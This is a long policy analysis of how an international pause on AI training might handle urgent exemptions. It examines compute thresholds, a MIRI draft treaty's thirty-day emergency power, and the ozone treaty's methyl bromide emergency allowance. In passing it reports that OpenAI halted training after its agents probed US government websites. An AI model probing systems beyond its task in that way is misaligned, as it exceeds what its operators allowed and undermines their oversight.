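# Emergency and provisional approval of AI training under an international pause

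## Why some training requests could not wait for the next meeting

An international pause on AI training would be an agreement among states not to train AI models above a set size, or permit others to do so. The agreement would need a way to handle exemptions, which are permissions to do something the pause otherwise forbids. Ordinarily, a request would get a full review, in which the usual decision-making body examines it with complete evidence. Some requests might not be able to wait for that. For example, a government facing an epidemic could want a model above the size limit within weeks, when the states that decide are not due to meet for another ten months. An emergency route is any procedure that grants an exemption faster than a full review because the applicant says the need is urgent.

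### Training runs and the limit on them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, computers give the model examples or tasks, measure how far its output falls short and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this many millions of times. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, mostly teaches a language model to predict text. Later rounds shape its conduct or add skills, and they also count as training because they change the parameters. Running a finished model, for example to answer a question or search software for flaws, does not change the parameters, so a pause that covered only training would not apply to it.

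A training run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster as figures that regulatory proposals often use. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, though real clusters would take longer because they fall well short of their rated speed. A run's duration is a poor guide to its size. A language model that Johns Hopkins University trained in 2010 took 21 days, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, but used only 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a 10²⁰ FLOPS cluster would complete in about half a millisecond.

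Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computation to a test of what a model can do because regulators can measure computation objectively and early, while tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve and developers need less computation for the same ability. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation would not halt AI progress even if it were below what companies commonly use, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

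Few proposals would permanently forbid everything above the threshold. Finke observes that most envisage an end to the agreement, because broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI along with the risks. The scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues includes licensing, which lets authorised actors operate clusters above the threshold. Finke also expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and thinks that an agreement which leaves them too little flexibility makes violations more likely. Exemptions are one way to give states that flexibility and keep them in the agreement without ending the pause.

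### What exists in December 2026

No international pause is in force, only voluntary delays and proposals. OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September, for the second time in three months, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Its competitor Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment (roughly, how reliably the model acts as its makers intend). According to the announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the delay. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time,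 but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

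None of this is a pause, and some of the people with the most influence over whether there is one do not want it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He argues instead for a slower pace, backed by legislation. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, Condon reported, and then told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so a successor will have to take up the call. Any account of emergency exemptions from a pause must therefore rely on draft texts, precedents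 from other fields and reasoning.

### The timing problem

The parties to the ozone treaty meet once a year, and those to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years. Large training runs have often taken up to ninety days, so a run could start and finish between meetings. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later with better ones would get a better result. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

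If urgent needs arise evenly through the year and the deciding body meets annually, the average wait is six months. In three cases out of four the wait is longer than ninety days, so a ninety-day training run that began at once would finish before the meeting. If the body meets every five years, the average wait is two and a half years, by which time probably no one would still want the model. These figures assume a decision at the first meeting, but treaty bodies commonly send technical questions to a committee first, so the actual wait could be longer.

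Amodei made a similar complaint about national politics in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A conference of states that meets for only a week or two a year is even slower.

A pause is partly meant to be slow, though. If the deciding body answered every request within days, the agreement would be closer to a licensing scheme with a short queue. So an applicant has to show that waiting would do a particular harm beyond inconvenience, and that the training could prevent that harm when running existing models could not.

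### Four requests

Four hypothetical requests show how differently that can turn out.

In a pandemic, a health ministry might ask to train a model above the limit to design vaccines or drugs against a new pathogen. Delay is dangerous because infections compound. If cases double every week, they multiply about twentyfold in thirty days. But any design would still have to go through trials and manufacture, and a ninety-day training run would itself use up much of the time that the fast permission was supposed to save. Existing models are the obvious first resort, and OpenAI already credits AI with helping to find treatments for diseases. A specialised model trained on proteins or viral genomes might also need so far less computation than a general one that it stayed under the limit and required no exemption. The request is strongest where researchers can name a step at which existing models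 have failed. Even then, they would be guessing that a larger model would succeed, because nobody can test it before training it.

A government facing a wave of cyberattacks might ask to train a stronger model to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, since every day of delay leaves hospitals or power companies exposed. Recent experience favours using existing models. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI systems found critical vulnerabilities in core internet infrastructure in the autumn of 2026, and how their disclosure became part of an urgent effort to strengthen software worldwide. A pause on training would also allow defenders to run more copies of a model they already have. The case for a new model becomes serious if the attackers have a better one. Under a working pause, they would have had to get it from better algorithms below the limit,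 from a state outside the agreement, or from someone breaking the agreement, in which case the government is dealing with a violation. A model trained for the defenders would also be worth stealing, because finding vulnerabilities is what Ball calls a "dual-use" capability, one that serves attack as well as defence.

**A dangerous fault.** A company discovers that a model already in wide use does something harmful, perhaps helping with weapons when a request is phrased in an unusual way, and asks to retrain it. The retraining might take much less computation than the original run. It could still need an exemption if the agreement counts computation over a model's whole life, because a model trained right up to the limit could not lawfully receive even a minor correction. The harm from delay depends on whether the company can take the model out of service. If it can, users lose a product for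 a while, though an older version may fill the gap. If hospitals or public services depend on the model, withdrawing it also does harm, and filters on its inputs and outputs may catch only part of the problem. If the model's parameters are already public, retraining does not fix the copies that other people hold. Even so, this looks like the best of the four cases for a quick permission, because the run can be small and its purpose narrow. Reviewers would mainly worry that a company might add new abilities and call it a repair.

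A state may ask to train above the limit because it believes a rival is secretly doing so. Existing models are little help, since the state fears falling behind. Finke considers a related case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. With a ninety-day training run, the outside country would have its model about seven months after construction starts, which is roughly the lead that Finke attributes to American models over Chinese ones.

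On those figures, a state that noticed the construction early would have time for inspections and an extraordinary meeting. A state that learned of a run already half finished, on chips the rival had hidden, might have only weeks. Its evidence would probably come from intelligence services unwilling to show it, so the claim would be hard to check. The rival, whether or not it had broken the pause, would treat a run started in response as a breach, and the pause might then largely collapse. Refusal carries a risk too. A state that can withdraw on four months' notice will not wait nine months for an answer, so an agreement with no fast procedure may push it to withdraw.

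### Fast routes to permission

The members of the treaty body can decide on a request between scheduled meetings, usually in writing, through an intersessional decision. The secretariat circulates the request, and members vote by a deadline or, under some rules, approve it by not objecting. The decision binds the members and preserves the states' consent. But it can take until the deadline, and a small ministry given three weeks to reply to a technical file may not read it closely.

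Provisional authorization is quicker because a smaller body or a single official can grant permission that takes effect at once. That permission lapses or is reconsidered when the full review ends. For AI training, the value of provisional authorization depends on whether the review or the training run finishes first. If the review takes thirty days, reviewers can stop a ninety-day run a third of the way through, but a three-day run will have produced a finished model well before they decide.

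The fastest route is to start training first and seek approval afterwards. The applicant begins without permission, under a rule that reviewers may later accept that the work could not wait. This is easier to defend for a small repair to a faulty model than for a response to a suspected violation, because other states would see a large run under way and could not tell whether it was an emergency or a breakout. If reviewers refuse approval after the run, the trained parameters still exist and are easy to copy.

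All of these powers permit training, but only emergency powers to stop it have yet been used on frontier models. When OpenAI halted its training in September, it needed no one else's consent and bore the loss itself, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quotes the company. It could also resume as soon as it judged its safeguards sufficient. A mistaken stop of that sort wastes some weeks of work, whereas a mistaken permission may produce the model that the pause was meant to prevent, and revoking the permission would not get rid of it. This is a good reason to let one official stop a run on thin evidence but require more people and better evidence to allow one. The reasoning weakens when the stopped run was meant to repair a faulty model that stays in use meanwhile.

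A single clause can also create the power both to tighten the rules quickly and to loosen them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the computation limit quickly, so that they can lower it as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Unless the text rules it out, regulators could use the same power to raise the limit, which would in effect exempt everyone at once.

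## A draft AI agreement and its thirty-day emergency power

One detailed draft of a pause contains such a clause, which would let a single official change the limit on computation overnight. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles and a commentary. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They published the draft in November 2025 and describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

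### Thresholds and organs

The draft agreement lets anyone train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold), a developer needs approval before starting, and officials may monitor the run. The draft bans training above the Strict Threshold. That limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that regulatory proposals often use, and some developers had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

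The draft exempts from monitoring any cluster with no more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold. States must put larger clusters in declared facilities where inspectors can monitor them.

Further training of a finished model has its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. This ceiling covers any training on a model that predates the agreement, however large the original run was, which makes it much easier for a company to repair a dangerous fault. If the original run took 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could use up to a thousandth of that on a repair without an exemption, though it would still need ordinary approval above 10²² FLOP. But the ceiling applies to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article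 on training contains a rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could therefore present a substantial upgrade as a series of repairs, and detecting this would depend on the officials who examine the code and data beforehand.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy and acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body handles the daily work, such as tracking chips, reviewing training runs and keeping a list of permitted training techniques. The Council appoints a Director-General to head the technical body for four years. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

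The Council consists of only two governments, which can confer on any day, so a request need not wait ten months for the next meeting. An amendment to the agreement takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The other member states may send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on amendments. If the United States and China both wanted a large training run, they could lawfully approve it almost at once, and no other member could stop them. The emergency clauses matter mainly when the two governments disagree or have not yet had time to agree.

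### The thirty-day power

Article III lets the Director-General make immediate changes, if they are time-sensitive and "inaction poses a security risk", to the computation thresholds, the size of cluster that states must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues want a technical body that can decide quickly because the field moves quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. They worry less about this steady progress, which amounts to a reduction of less than 10% a month and hardly calls for emergency powers, than about sudden jumps that may come with little warning. Their example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. The researchers who produced the threefold figure estimate that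 the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery of that size, a run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP could produce what had previously taken 10²⁴. Runs that inspectors had already approved might finish before two governments agreed on a lower limit.

That is a reason to lower the limit quickly, but the clause covers "changes" to the thresholds without specifying a direction. Suppose a government facing a wave of cyberattacks persuades the Director-General that its defenders need a stronger model. Inaction would then pose a security risk in the ordinary sense, and Article II defines twenty terms but not "security risk". As worded, the clause would allow the Director-General to raise the Strict Threshold for everyone for thirty days.

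The notes accompanying the draft mostly support a narrower reading. Those on Article XIV, which deals with revising the agreement, describe the agreement as resilient to pressure to relax thresholds because relaxing them takes consensus in the Council. The example given of changing the limit on unmonitored clusters is a cut from sixteen H100s to eight. Other passages are neutral. Under Article XIII the technical body tests new models to learn whether the thresholds need revising, up or down, and in the notes on Article IV it is expected to adjust them "however merited". MIRI's *Summary* of the draft refers only to "emergency updates to key thresholds".

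Scher and colleagues probably intended the power for tightening the limits, or at least assumed that nobody could use it to loosen them without both governments' agreement. A tribunal that read the clause in light of the agreement's purpose might well interpret it the same way. In an emergency, though, the Director-General would interpret it first, and the notes would not be binding unless the states adopted them with the text. A few more words in Article III would settle whether the power can be used to loosen the limits.

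The draft is less clear about whether a Council member can cancel an emergency change during the thirty days. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for urgent ones. The draft's notes add that the body's rapid decisions are subject to veto by any member. On that reading, either government could cancel a change within the hour. But the emergency clause provides that changes remain in effect for thirty days, and it mentions the veto only in relation to what happens afterwards. A Director-General could argue that this specific clause overrides the general one, in which case no member could veto an emergency change until the thirty days had passed.

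Either reading creates a problem. If the veto applies at once, the Director-General cannot loosen the limits against the wishes of the United States or China, even by reissuing a lapsed change, because the government that objected could veto it again. But either government could also cancel an emergency reduction when its own companies were about to start a large run, which is the situation the power is meant for. If the veto has to wait, a reduction would hold for a month, but so would an increase, and a month is long enough to complete a run far larger than the ban allows.

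Under this second reading, nothing in the draft prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day. Neither the articles on reviews and revision (XIII and XIV) nor the notes limit repetition. The Council can recall a Director-General, but recall appears to require consensus, so a government that liked the change could block the recall.

Separate rules for reductions and increases would avoid most of this. A reduction could take effect immediately and be protected from veto for thirty days, while an increase could take effect only after both governments consent in writing. Scher and colleagues recognise in their notes on Article XIV that overzealous officials might impose restrictions with little or no benefit, which is a reason to keep the thirty-day expiry for reductions as well.

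The paper cites precedents for much of the draft, but none for the thirty-day power. The nearest is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states can approve administrative or technical changes more easily than amendments. The paper also leaves many technical details to later annexes, but it does not mark the emergency clause as one of them, so that does not explain the clause's gaps.

Another clause would limit the damage from a mistaken increase. No run above 10²² FLOP may begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility approve it in writing. Either may refuse or demand modifications, and both must check that the developer uses only techniques from the permitted list, which the emergency power does not cover. If the Director-General raised the Strict Threshold against China's wishes, a Chinese inspector could still block any run above 10²² FLOP. The protection is weaker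 if the Council grows, because a third member would have a veto but no inspector on site.

### Exemptions above the ban

Article IV sets out the ordinary way to exceed the limit. The technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. A carveout can permit runs above the Strict Threshold under the technical body's supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between the two thresholds. It stands without a vote unless a Council member vetoes it.

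The exemption clause may be the quickest route in the draft for an urgent applicant, although it does not require the applicant to show urgency. It also sets no maximum size for the exempted run and no sunset, the date on which a permission ends unless someone renews it. Officials could also use the clause before an emergency arises. If the technical body had already exempted models for vaccine design, a health ministry facing an epidemic would need little more than the inspectors' signatures. That seems a better way to handle foreseeable emergencies than asking one official to judge a new request under pressure.

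The safety test is harder to apply. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settled for a limit on computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A Director-General who must judge whether a larger run is safe faces the same problem. If a model learns only from protein structures, its data and purpose offer some reassurance. A general model for finding software flaws offers much less, because attackers could use that ability too. The cyber-defence request therefore fits this clause badly but fits the wording of the thirty-day power rather well, which is another reason to settle whether that power can be used to loosen limits.

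The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so one could arrive after the run has started. The United States and China can both object beforehand through their inspectors, so a late veto from either would usually mean it had changed its mind, perhaps after an election or an unrelated dispute. Members that join the Council later would have only the veto, and they might not learn of the exemption in time, because the clause does not require anyone to notify them before the run begins.

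The draft has no rule for a run whose exemption ends partway through, but Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. This implies that a state would have to stop a run that had lost its exemption, and the same should apply if a temporary increase in the threshold lapsed on the thirtieth day. Article IV does not require anyone to delete the partly trained model. The technical body can also order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. That order is one of its decisions, so on the plain wording of Article III the government hosting the run could veto it.

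### Acting before asking

In one case, the draft lets a state act first and report later. Article V normally requires fourteen days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, approval from the technical body, and a chance for inspectors to watch. A state that moves chips in an emergency, for safety or security reasons, only has to notify the technical body and the Council "as soon as practicable". The technical body then verifies that the transfer happened as reported.

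The clause is loose because it doesn't define an emergency or set a final date for the notice. It is still fairly safe, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and states must submit a register of their larger clusters and update it at least every ninety days. If a flood threatens a data centre, its owner can move the chips and inspectors can count them the following week. Inspectors can order the chips back if the claimed emergency turns out to be false. The training limits still apply to the chips wherever they go, so Article V gives no permission to train. However, a government might use an emergency transfer to gather the hardware for a forbidden run and gain some days before inspectors caught up.

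The draft has no equivalent for training. A state that began a banned run and sought approval afterwards would be in danger, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against such attempts, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Milder steps such as sanctions ordinarily come first, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons at the outset or as soon as security permits, and the Council reviews the action. A state with credible evidence may therefore attack a data centre before it has to justify the attack, but it may not begin a training run before it has approval.

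One sentence in Article IV slightly qualifies this. After a state has discovered and halted a run above the thresholds, the run may resume with the technical body's approval. This may be meant for honest mistakes, such as a university failing to report a run of 10²³ FLOP. But the sentence refers only to "the designated thresholds", without distinguishing between the monitored level and the ban, and it does not mention the conditions for an exemption. A developer with a half-finished forbidden run could try to use this provision, but would still have to overcome the presumption in Article II and a possible veto.

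A state that suspects a rival of secret training therefore may not train in response. It can raise a concern, which the other state must clarify within five days, and it can ask for an inspection. But inspections need consensus in the Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Leaving the agreement is also slow. A state must give twelve months' notice, three times the period that Finke recommends, and during that year it must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If the draft worked as written, a frightened government would have no lawful way to join a race and would have to choose between diplomacy and Protective Actions. A government with nuclear weapons might not respect that restriction.

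### The version published with the book

A slightly earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same numerical thresholds and nearly the same thirty-day clause, but different institutions. Every member state has a vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. A fifteen-member Executive Council supervises an international agency and its Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the Executive Council, but no member has a veto.

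After an emergency change, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails to do so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a new threshold in force. Exempting a particular activity takes a two-thirds vote of the Council, which is ten members if the fraction refers to the full fifteen. It could therefore be easier to raise the limit for the whole world than to exempt a single vaccine project. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, but an applicant with eight supporters would have a better chance of getting a higher threshold than an exemption.

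The November draft removed this oddity by dropping the votes. The technical body grants an exemption, and a single Council member can defeat it by objecting. This is faster, since nobody has to assemble a majority, but it lets the United States and China block each other's medical projects. Under the book version, both governments could oppose an exemption and be outvoted. Probably neither would accept such a system for a technology this important. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and the veto is presumably part of what it would take to get them to join.

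The two texts also differ on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a developer who reports such a run and hears nothing for thirty days has approval. This protects applicants from delays at an overworked office and gives a government with an urgent need a date to plan around. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, and the applicant's state can only appeal to the Director-General or the Council. In practice, the rule would mainly help applicants whose files officials had overlooked.

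The November draft requires both inspectors to sign before a run can start, so no run is approved by default. An urgent run could start the same afternoon if both were willing, but it might never start if one was not, because inspectors have no deadline and need not give reasons. A state could complain to the Council, but the Council has two members and acts by consensus, so the government whose inspector had refused could block any action.

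The book version also treats silence as consent to amendments. If the Council recommends an amendment and no member state rejects it within ninety days, it takes effect. Unlike the November procedure, this form of intersessional decision requires every state's consent, but the ninety-day wait would make it of little use in an emergency.

### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), written two years earlier, uses emergency provisions for a different purpose. Like the later draft, it proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. National regulation would start at 10²¹ FLOP. Article IV commits each state to prepare plans for detecting and quickly halting dangerous development, and to test them regularly. For instance, a state might show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the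 limit, or cut off online access to a model. Leaders would also have an international hotline for AI threats.

The text has no procedure for exemptions, urgent or not. A state with a pressing need could ask the yearly conference in Geneva to revise the threshold, but Miotti expects revisions to lower it as algorithms improve. An agency that the states would negotiate later could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The state's other option would be to withdraw on six months' notice.

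A health ministry could not fall back on the largest existing models either, because the ban covers possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their own draft lets people keep running such models, which makes a refusal to train new ones easier to defend.

A treaty without an exemption clause protects officials from pressure to grant exemptions, because they have no power to do so. An emergency power to stop a training run also cannot be used to start one. But Finke's warning that inflexible agreements invite violations applies strongly to such a treaty. If lives were at stake, a government would have to break the treaty, leave it or wait for a conference that might refuse its request.

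### Objections and the authors' replies

Some critics of a long halt believe that AI could soon do much of the research needed to make more capable AI safe. If so, a short pause would be enough, and stronger models would be useful during it. Scher and colleagues accept that relying on AI for this research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But they call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might be untrustworthy, and building more capable ones to help adds to the danger.

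This disagreement would come up repeatedly in requests for exemptions. The uses that Article IV names include safety evaluations, but not training a larger model for safety research. A research team could argue that its project belongs with the "other activities" that the Director-General deems safe, and could ask independent experts to confirm that no smaller experiment would do. The Director-General would then have to decide, for that one model, the question on which the critics and the authors disagree.

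Another objection is that the agreement could concentrate power by putting chips, training runs and researchers under surveillance that governments might abuse. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but consider the present course worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people at one company. They suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. The thirty-day power falls short of these safeguards. The Director-General exercises it alone, its trigger is undefined, and the Director-General has no duty to publish reasons, although a state that attacks a data centre under Article XII does.

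Another criticism is that the draft leaves the world's AI chips in existence, so a state that broke the agreement could start training soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Emergency permissions also depend on keeping the chips, because an exemption is useful in a crisis only if the hardware is ready. But while the hardware is ready, a mistaken change to the threshold could have consequences within days.

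The paper acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss, though it expects states to work up to the full agreement in stages. Negotiators who took up the draft after such a shock would have little time to notice that its emergency clause might loosen restrictions as well as tighten them.

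## The ozone treaty's twenty-tonne emergency allowance

The emergency clause in the MIRI draft limits how long a change may last but not how large it may be. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, instead limits the quantity of one pesticide that may be used in an emergency. A member state (a "party") may use up to 20 tonnes without prior permission, and experts examine the case afterwards.

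The pesticide is methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers put into soil before planting and that millers and shippers use against pests in buildings and cargo. In September 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would cut it by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003 and stop in 2005, while developing countries would stop in 2015. The ban applies to "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a farmer's use of old stock does not count. The ban also does not cover quarantine treatments or the fumigation of goods shortly before export.

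### The ordinary route

A government that still needs methyl bromide after the gas's phase-out date can nominate a "critical use". The tests are in *Decision IX/6*, from UNEP (the UN Environment Programme, which runs the treaty's Secretariat), which the parties adopted at the same 1997 meeting. The government must determine that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption", and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The user must have taken all feasible steps to reduce the amount and the emissions. Existing stocks must be unable to meet the need, and someone must be making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. Developed countries must show that they have research programmes for this.

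The nomination then goes to the treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), and its committee on methyl bromide. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say that they cannot assess the request. Under Decision IX/6, they apply every test except market disruption, which is left to the nominating government. A 2005 UNEP draft on a handbook for applicants made the government responsible for supplying enough information for the committee to judge the other tests.

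The yearly Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision, usually as a short table. For example, UNEP's *Decision XXX/9* for 2019 allowed Canada 5.261 tonnes for strawberry plants and South Africa 40 tonnes for houses and 1 tonne for mills.

This process is slow. In 2024 Canada nominated 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The committee recommended the full amount that May, in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), but the nursery would not use the gas until 2025. A grower who faces the same pest every year can tolerate that wait, but one who finds a new pest in March, with planting due in April, needs a faster route.

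### Twenty tonnes on notice

The parties approved an emergency clause together with the phase-out schedule and the critical-use criteria. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), a group of developed countries had agreed on all three, and the British representative presented them to the meeting.

The clause is UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, which is two sentences long. A party with an "emergency event" notifies the Secretariat and may then consume up to 20 tonnes without waiting for a reply. Afterwards, the Secretariat and TEAP evaluate the use by the ordinary critical-use criteria and report to the next Meeting of the Parties. The meeting reviews the case and gives guidance on future emergencies, including whether 20 tonnes is the right figure.

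The decision does not define an emergency event. The US Department of Agriculture's *Update on Montreal Protocol Actions* reported that Charlie Rawls, a department official, gave "unanticipated pest outbreaks or infestations" as examples when he spoke to a research conference that November. That reading is sensible, but a government could defend a looser one. It is also unclear whether the 20 tonnes applies to each event or each year, so a country with two outbreaks in one year could argue for 40 tonnes.

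The later evaluation also has problems. Decision IX/7 does not specify what evidence the party must send, and some of the criteria suit a sudden outbreak poorly. For example, a government is unlikely to have a research programme on a pest that has only just arrived. The test on existing stocks would be hard to apply even with a year, because only parties that apply for critical uses have to report what they hold. TEAP thought in 2024 that unreported stocks might be substantial, at around 1,000 tonnes. If the experts conclude that the emergency was not genuine, the gas will already have been released into the soil and then the air. The decision provides for guidance on future cases but no penalty for the party.

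A year earlier, the parties had written a stricter clause for other ozone-depleting substances, including the CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) used as propellants in asthma inhalers. Governments could obtain "essential-use" exemptions for these substances. The clause, paragraph 10 of UNEP's *Decision VIII/9*, has the same 20-tonne ceiling, but the party must apply, and the Secretariat must consult TEAP and authorize the use before it happens. Where possible, the Secretariat is to provide the quantity by transferring an existing exemption, so the total does not rise. The next meeting reviews the matter and takes "appropriate action", a broader phrase than the "guidance" of Decision IX/7. In a later review of the rules, UNEP interpreted this process as open to all nominating parties, including developing countries.

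The parties did not explain in their decisions why methyl bromide got the looser treatment. Timing may be part of the reason, because an infestation can ruin a crop within one planting season, while a drug manufacturer can usually foresee a propellant shortage. The methyl bromide clause was also part of a bargain over a new ban, and governments with worried farmers stood to gain from a permission that no outside body could refuse.

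### A thin record

The one clear case of an emergency authorization for an essential use dates from 1997, when the United States received permission for three tonnes of CFC-12 for sterile aerosol talc, which doctors spray to stop fluid from building up around the lungs. UNEP's *Annex VI*, a table of essential-use exemptions for 1998 and 1999, mentions it in a footnote and lists roughly 3,900 tonnes of ordinary American exemptions. The authorization presumably came under Decision VIII/9, which was then the only emergency clause for such substances.

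The public record on methyl bromide is even thinner. There is no well-documented case of a party using Decision IX/7, and therefore no published evaluation showing how strictly the experts apply the criteria afterwards. A party may nonetheless have used it. The clause remains in force, according to InforMEA, the UN's database of environmental agreements, and the Government of Canada (2024) still lists emergency use as a separate exempt category in its rules.

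Several things could explain a lack of use. According to USDA, the clause applied only after the phase-out, so developed countries did not need it before 2005. By then many growers had critical-use exemptions, and some countries had large stocks. An environmental group told the parties in 2004 that American stockpiles appeared to exceed 40% of the country's baseline consumption. A fumigation permitted by the treaty could also still be illegal under national law. Rawls pointed out in 1997 that the US Clean Air Act provided for no exemptions, although the Protocol did.

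So the record cannot show that the 20-tonne limit deterred false claims. At most, it shows that countries did not often use the emergency clause as a second route to exemptions, and that may be because the ordinary exemptions were generous.

### The extraordinary meeting of March 2004

A government that needed more than 20 tonnes of methyl bromide had to persuade the other parties. In November 2003, the parties ran out of time to agree on critical uses for 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries. Their next ordinary meeting, in Prague, was not until November 2004, about five weeks before the ban took effect. If they had waited until then, farmers would have had to plan the season, and manufacturers their production, without knowing how much methyl bromide would be lawful.

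The parties therefore held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004. Even this accelerated procedure took a lot of work. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) records two informal consultations beforehand, in Buenos Aires and Montreal. At the meeting itself, the 113 governments attending set up three working groups.

The expert committee had also re-examined 47 nominations over the winter, totalling 10,514 tonnes. It had earlier marked these as "noted" because it could not see why the alternatives would fail but had accepted each government's statement that they would. When it had to choose, the committee recommended 44 of them in whole or in part, for 8,511 tonnes. This was about a fifth less than the original tonnage, although some of the reduction came from governments lowering their own requests. The reduction roughly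 indicates how much difference an advance check makes, and Decision IX/7 gives up that check.

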